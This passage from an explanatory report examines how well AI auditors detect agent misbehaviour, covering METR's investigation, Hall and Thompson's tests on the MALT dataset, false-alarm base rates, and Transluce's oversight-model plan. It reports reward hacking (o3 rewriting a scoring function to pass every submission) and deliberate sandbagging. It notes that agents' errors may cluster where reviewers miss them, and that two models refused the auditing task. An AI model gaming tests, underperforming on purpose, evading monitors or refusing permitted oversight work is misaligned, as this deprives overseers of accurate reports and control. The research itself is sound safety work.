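The checks worked best where the investigators could compare results with a known answer. AI readers had helped estimate when each action took place, using moments when an agent saw the time. The investigators hid each known time in turn and compared it with the estimate. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is less informative about stretches with few of them. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a separate check.

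In another check, the investigators had a reader trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, to find out how complete an early set of transcripts was. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the reader traced three of these. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search, so the first search had missed at least half of those that could be traced. With better instructions and a fuller set of transcripts, a later search of 100 messages found the exact action that produced 93 of them and likely authors for six more.

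Judgements about motives and deception had no such key. People spot-checked them, but short excerpts made little sense without context, and the readers' reports were long, hard to follow and often made the most important findings hard to spot. For several of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis. They write that they had to defer to the readers "to a substantial extent in practice". Critiques are supposed to give people an easier task than the original one, but here they did so only for some questions.

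*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The errors people find in spot checks may therefore be unrepresentative of those they miss.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors. But nobody could have read this much material in the time available, so the practical alternative to using the readers was a far smaller investigation.

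### Testing auditors on labelled records

METR's experience gives examples of errors but no error rates. Hall and Thompson set out to measure those rates in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), using records that people had already labelled.

The records came from MALT, a collection METR (2025) released in October 2025. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. Reviewers confirmed 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking and 1,014 harmless runs. The collection also includes about 1,500 prompted runs, most relevant to sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). For these, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's written reasoning.

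In METR's original tests, the best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for real users. They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task.

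With the cut-off set so that 5% of harmless runs raised a false alarm, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the scoring function to pass every submission. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

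A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. The table assumes 100,000 runs and an auditor that catches 98% of the runs with misbehaviour.

| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 3% | 2,940 | 4,850 | 38% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At these error rates, that ratio would occur if just over 3% of runs were bad. If a company's agents misbehaved once in a thousand runs, it would get about 50 false alarms for each real one, and tired reviewers might start dismissing alarms.

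Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of this kind has to correct for the auditor's errors. If $f$ is the share of runs it flags, $t$ its catch rate and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the share of bad runs is

$$b = \frac{f - a}{t - a}$$

If 1% of runs are bad, the auditor above flags 5.93% of all runs, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if its false-alarm rate is 4.5% on a new set of tasks and the developer still assumes 5%, the estimate falls to about 0.5%, half the true figure. Estimates of rare behaviour therefore need fresh human labels from the setting where the auditor is used.

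METR found many of the natural cases in MALT through odd scores and keyword searches, so cheating that produces an ordinary score and matches no keywords is probably under-represented. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism, and it does not consider a strong result on MALT necessary or sufficient for detecting real risks. In METR's tests, access to the agents' written reasoning was key to catching sandbagging, but AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

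Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, a question that METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol left open.

Better labels might come from experiments instead of reviewers. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an oversight model on questions that a computer program can settle. To test for sandbagging, for example, a program gives a model the same tasks with and without a note saying that they are a safety evaluation, then measures any drop in quality. The oversight model learns to predict the results of many such programs. Steinhardt argues that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program produces the answer. In the sandbagging example, however, Qwen3-32B rates the quality of the replies, so the program would accurately record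 those ratings, including any that were wrong.
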